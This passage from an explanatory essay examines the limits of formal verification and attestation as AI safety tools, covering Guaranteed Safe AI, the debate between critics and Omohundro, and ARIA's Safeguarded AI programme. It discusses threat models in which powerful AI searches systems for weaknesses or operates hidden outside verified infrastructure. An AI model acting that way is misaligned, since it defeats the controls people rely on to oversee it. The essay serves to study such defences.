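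A proof of inference shows which model produced a reply, but not that the reply is honest or that the model is committed to anything. It also covers only the run it describes, and the provider may be running another program at the same time.

### Weaknesses in the cryptography

Both methods fail if someone breaks the cryptography they use. A person who could forge the manufacturer's signatures could attest to any software, and a person who could find two sets of weights with the same fingerprint could swap one for the other.

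On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so outsiders can't yet tell whether any particular attestation scheme or proof system depends on the affected ones. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The findings don't affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, a US government agency, because those rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027. A software update can't do the same for a chip that has an older signature method fixed in its circuits.

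### From the output to the action

Jesse Clifton's research agenda on cooperation and conflict among AI systems (2019–2020) describes two robots that play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons at the same moment. Each has the other's source code, and both programs output "cooperate". But nobody has verified that a program's output controls its robot's arm. A robot with crossed wires could press "defect" even though its program, correctly proved and attested, outputs "cooperate". Clifton calls this a credibility gap. DupocBot loses its protection against exploitation in this case, because its proof covers only the other program's output.

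A camera could watch the button, but then someone has to verify the camera and its connection. The camera still helps, because a cheat now has to defeat two devices, but adding devices never proves that the whole arrangement is secure.

The gap is easier to close when the action is digital. If the escrow service's owner keeps a copy of the bank password, the owner can make by hand a payment that the attested layer has blocked. The bank can prevent this by accepting only payment orders signed with the key that the program created in protected memory. The buyer then has to trust the bank, which most buyers already do. The arrival of the goods is still a physical event, and the program relies on the courier's report of it.

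Ciliberto and colleagues deal with such assumptions partly by contract. Before signing, the parties review the evidence that each tool behaves as modeled and record who is responsible for each remaining assumption. If a courier's false confirmation releases the money, the buyer at least knows whom to hold responsible.

### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more general version of this point in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof shows what follows from axioms, so if the axioms define an abstract machine, one can prove what a program does on that machine. In the eight-line program, for example, adding 1 to 5 gives 6 by definition. A physical computer gives 6 only if its circuits work, and people can learn whether they work only from experience. Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee what a program will do when it runs on a real machine.

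The article caused an uproar, and ten computer scientists complained in a letter that it misrepresented their field. They said people in the field already knew that their proofs were about models. The logician Jon Barwise replied that the same gap between model and reality exists throughout applied mathematics. An engineer's calculation that a bridge will hold is also about a model of the bridge, and people don't take that as a reason to stop doing such calculations.

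Fetzer was right about the logic, as these replies largely concede. But proofs are still useful, because a proof reduces countless possible failures to a short list of assumptions that people can test. Many programs also rely on the same assumptions about a processor, so evidence for those assumptions accumulates. The seL4 kernel supports this view, since its known bugs lie in the parts and assumptions that its proofs don't cover. Unlike a bridge, however, a program can face attackers who look for errors in the engineer's model.

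### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending proofs from programs to their effects on the world. In their approach, a world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model, or at least that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

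The steering network is a small example. Its world model is the limits on wind and sensor error, its specification is that the car stays on the road, and its verifier is Marabou combined with a proof assistant.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed a stricter version, called Provably Safe AI, in 2023. They argue that powerful AI will search software, hardware and institutions for weaknesses, and will probably find them wherever nobody has proved there are none. The same AI can write the missing proofs, and a small checker can confirm them. Even a superintelligence can't do what mathematics or physics rules out, so a correct proof would protect people however clever the attacker was. They also propose tamper-sensing hardware that erases its keys when someone opens it, which would address the physical attacks on attestation if anyone could build it reliably.

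### The critics and the replies

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, supports formal methods as one safety measure among several but thinks their advocates claim too much. Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four levels: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. Formal methods face a serious difficulty at each step from one level to the next.

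One objection is that the weights of even a small language model are far beyond what verification tools can handle. Omohundro largely accepts this and proposes to leave the network unverified. Before acting anywhere dangerous, the AI would have to write a program or control policy together with a proof that it is safe. Another participant in the discussion thought this would make such systems cripplingly uncompetitive, and Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at what it does best. Omohundro's proposal works where people can wait for a proof, as with a hotel booking, but elsewhere companies would have a reason to skip the proof.

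A proof about how a program will act in the world also depends on a model of that world. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Hatfield-Dodds adds that relying on a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality. Omohundro answers that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers already have precise models of beams, fluids and circuits that agree with those laws. The proofs also need only bounds on what might happen, not exact predictions.

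Omohundro's answer is reasonable for a beam but not for a living cell. Knowing the fundamental laws doesn't let anyone calculate what a new virus would do, and biologists' models come from experiments with many gaps. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that what they make is safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

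Even good engineering models can fail against an adversary. Omohundro acknowledges that someone could tamper with the manufacture of steel beams so that they no longer behave as engineers assume, and concludes that formal models must include such weaknesses. But people can only include the weaknesses they have thought of. Rowhammer, for example, went unnoticed for years because models of memory treated neighbouring rows as independent.

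The specification is also a problem. A reader of Dickson's essay asked how anyone could prove that a program never sends a harmless-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. The proof would need a model of every other system on the internet. Omohundro responds that the database's owners should instead prove that no series of requests can harm it. This is a better division of labour, but it protects only verified systems, and people can't replace their bodies with verified ones.

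Hatfield-Dodds also argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around it. In a biology laboratory, a specification would have to block dangerous work without blocking legitimate research on the same organisms. Omohundro agrees that many philosophical questions remain open, and would start with narrower rules for things like voting, banking and communication. A critic in the discussion replied that these narrower rules leave out AI-designed bioweapons, one of the main reasons for wanting guarantees.

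Some people hope to avoid dangerous agents by using AI only as a tool for writing verified software. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this is unstable, since a short loop that keeps asking the tool for the best next action turns it into an agent. Omohundro would restrict what AI hardware can run, but admits that an AI hidden outside the verified infrastructure is a potentially huge problem. The designs Omohundro considers safe in the long run require every AI to operate within one proved infrastructure, and bringing that about is a political problem that a proof can't solve.

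### A bet on a lock

The two sides found a small test case in a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Goldhaber and Omohundro had listed such a lock among their suggested projects. Omohundro proposes separating the part that senses the key's shape from the part that checks it, because lockpickers rely on ordinary locks doing both at once.

Even for a lock, the specification is difficult. A participant asked whether a device shaped like a key, with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors, would count as a pick. Omohundro replied that a security claim always refers to a stated class of attackers. That is true, but someone buying a lock wants it to keep out all burglars, including those the claim doesn't cover.

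Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 from a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Hatfield-Dodds wins if nobody has verified a design and built at least three such locks by the end of 2026. Otherwise, the co-author wins if the locks survive credible attempts by experts to defeat them through the end of 2027. The co-author later put the chance of meeting the first deadline below 10%, because no relevant project had started. That estimate is better evidence of how little work people have done on physical proofs than of whether such a lock is possible.

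### Safeguarded AI in late 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would let an AI control something like a power grid only with a proof of safety relative to a world model.

ARIA has since cancelled the selection of a team for the machine-learning part of the programme and widened the toolkit to cover software, hardware and multi-agent systems, according to a November 2025 interview (ARIA, 2025). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* gives two reasons. Frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training its own models to building tools for proofs and specifications. Timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had also become less likely, so ARIA turned to making society more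 resilient.

Cybersecurity is now the main application. In the 2026 call for proposals in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA asks which security-critical systems are the most ambitious that people can verify today. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice of the call, lists £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds verified defences and £2 million to £3 million for a team that attacks them. Paying attackers is a sensible way to look for gaps that the proofs don't cover.

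According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, several early theory projects have closed, others are still active, and the programme still accepts proposals for verified components. The programme still aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify physical systems as well as software. But its first large applications are in software, where people wrote the rules that the world model has to describe, so these applications won't show whether anyone can build an adequate world model for biology.
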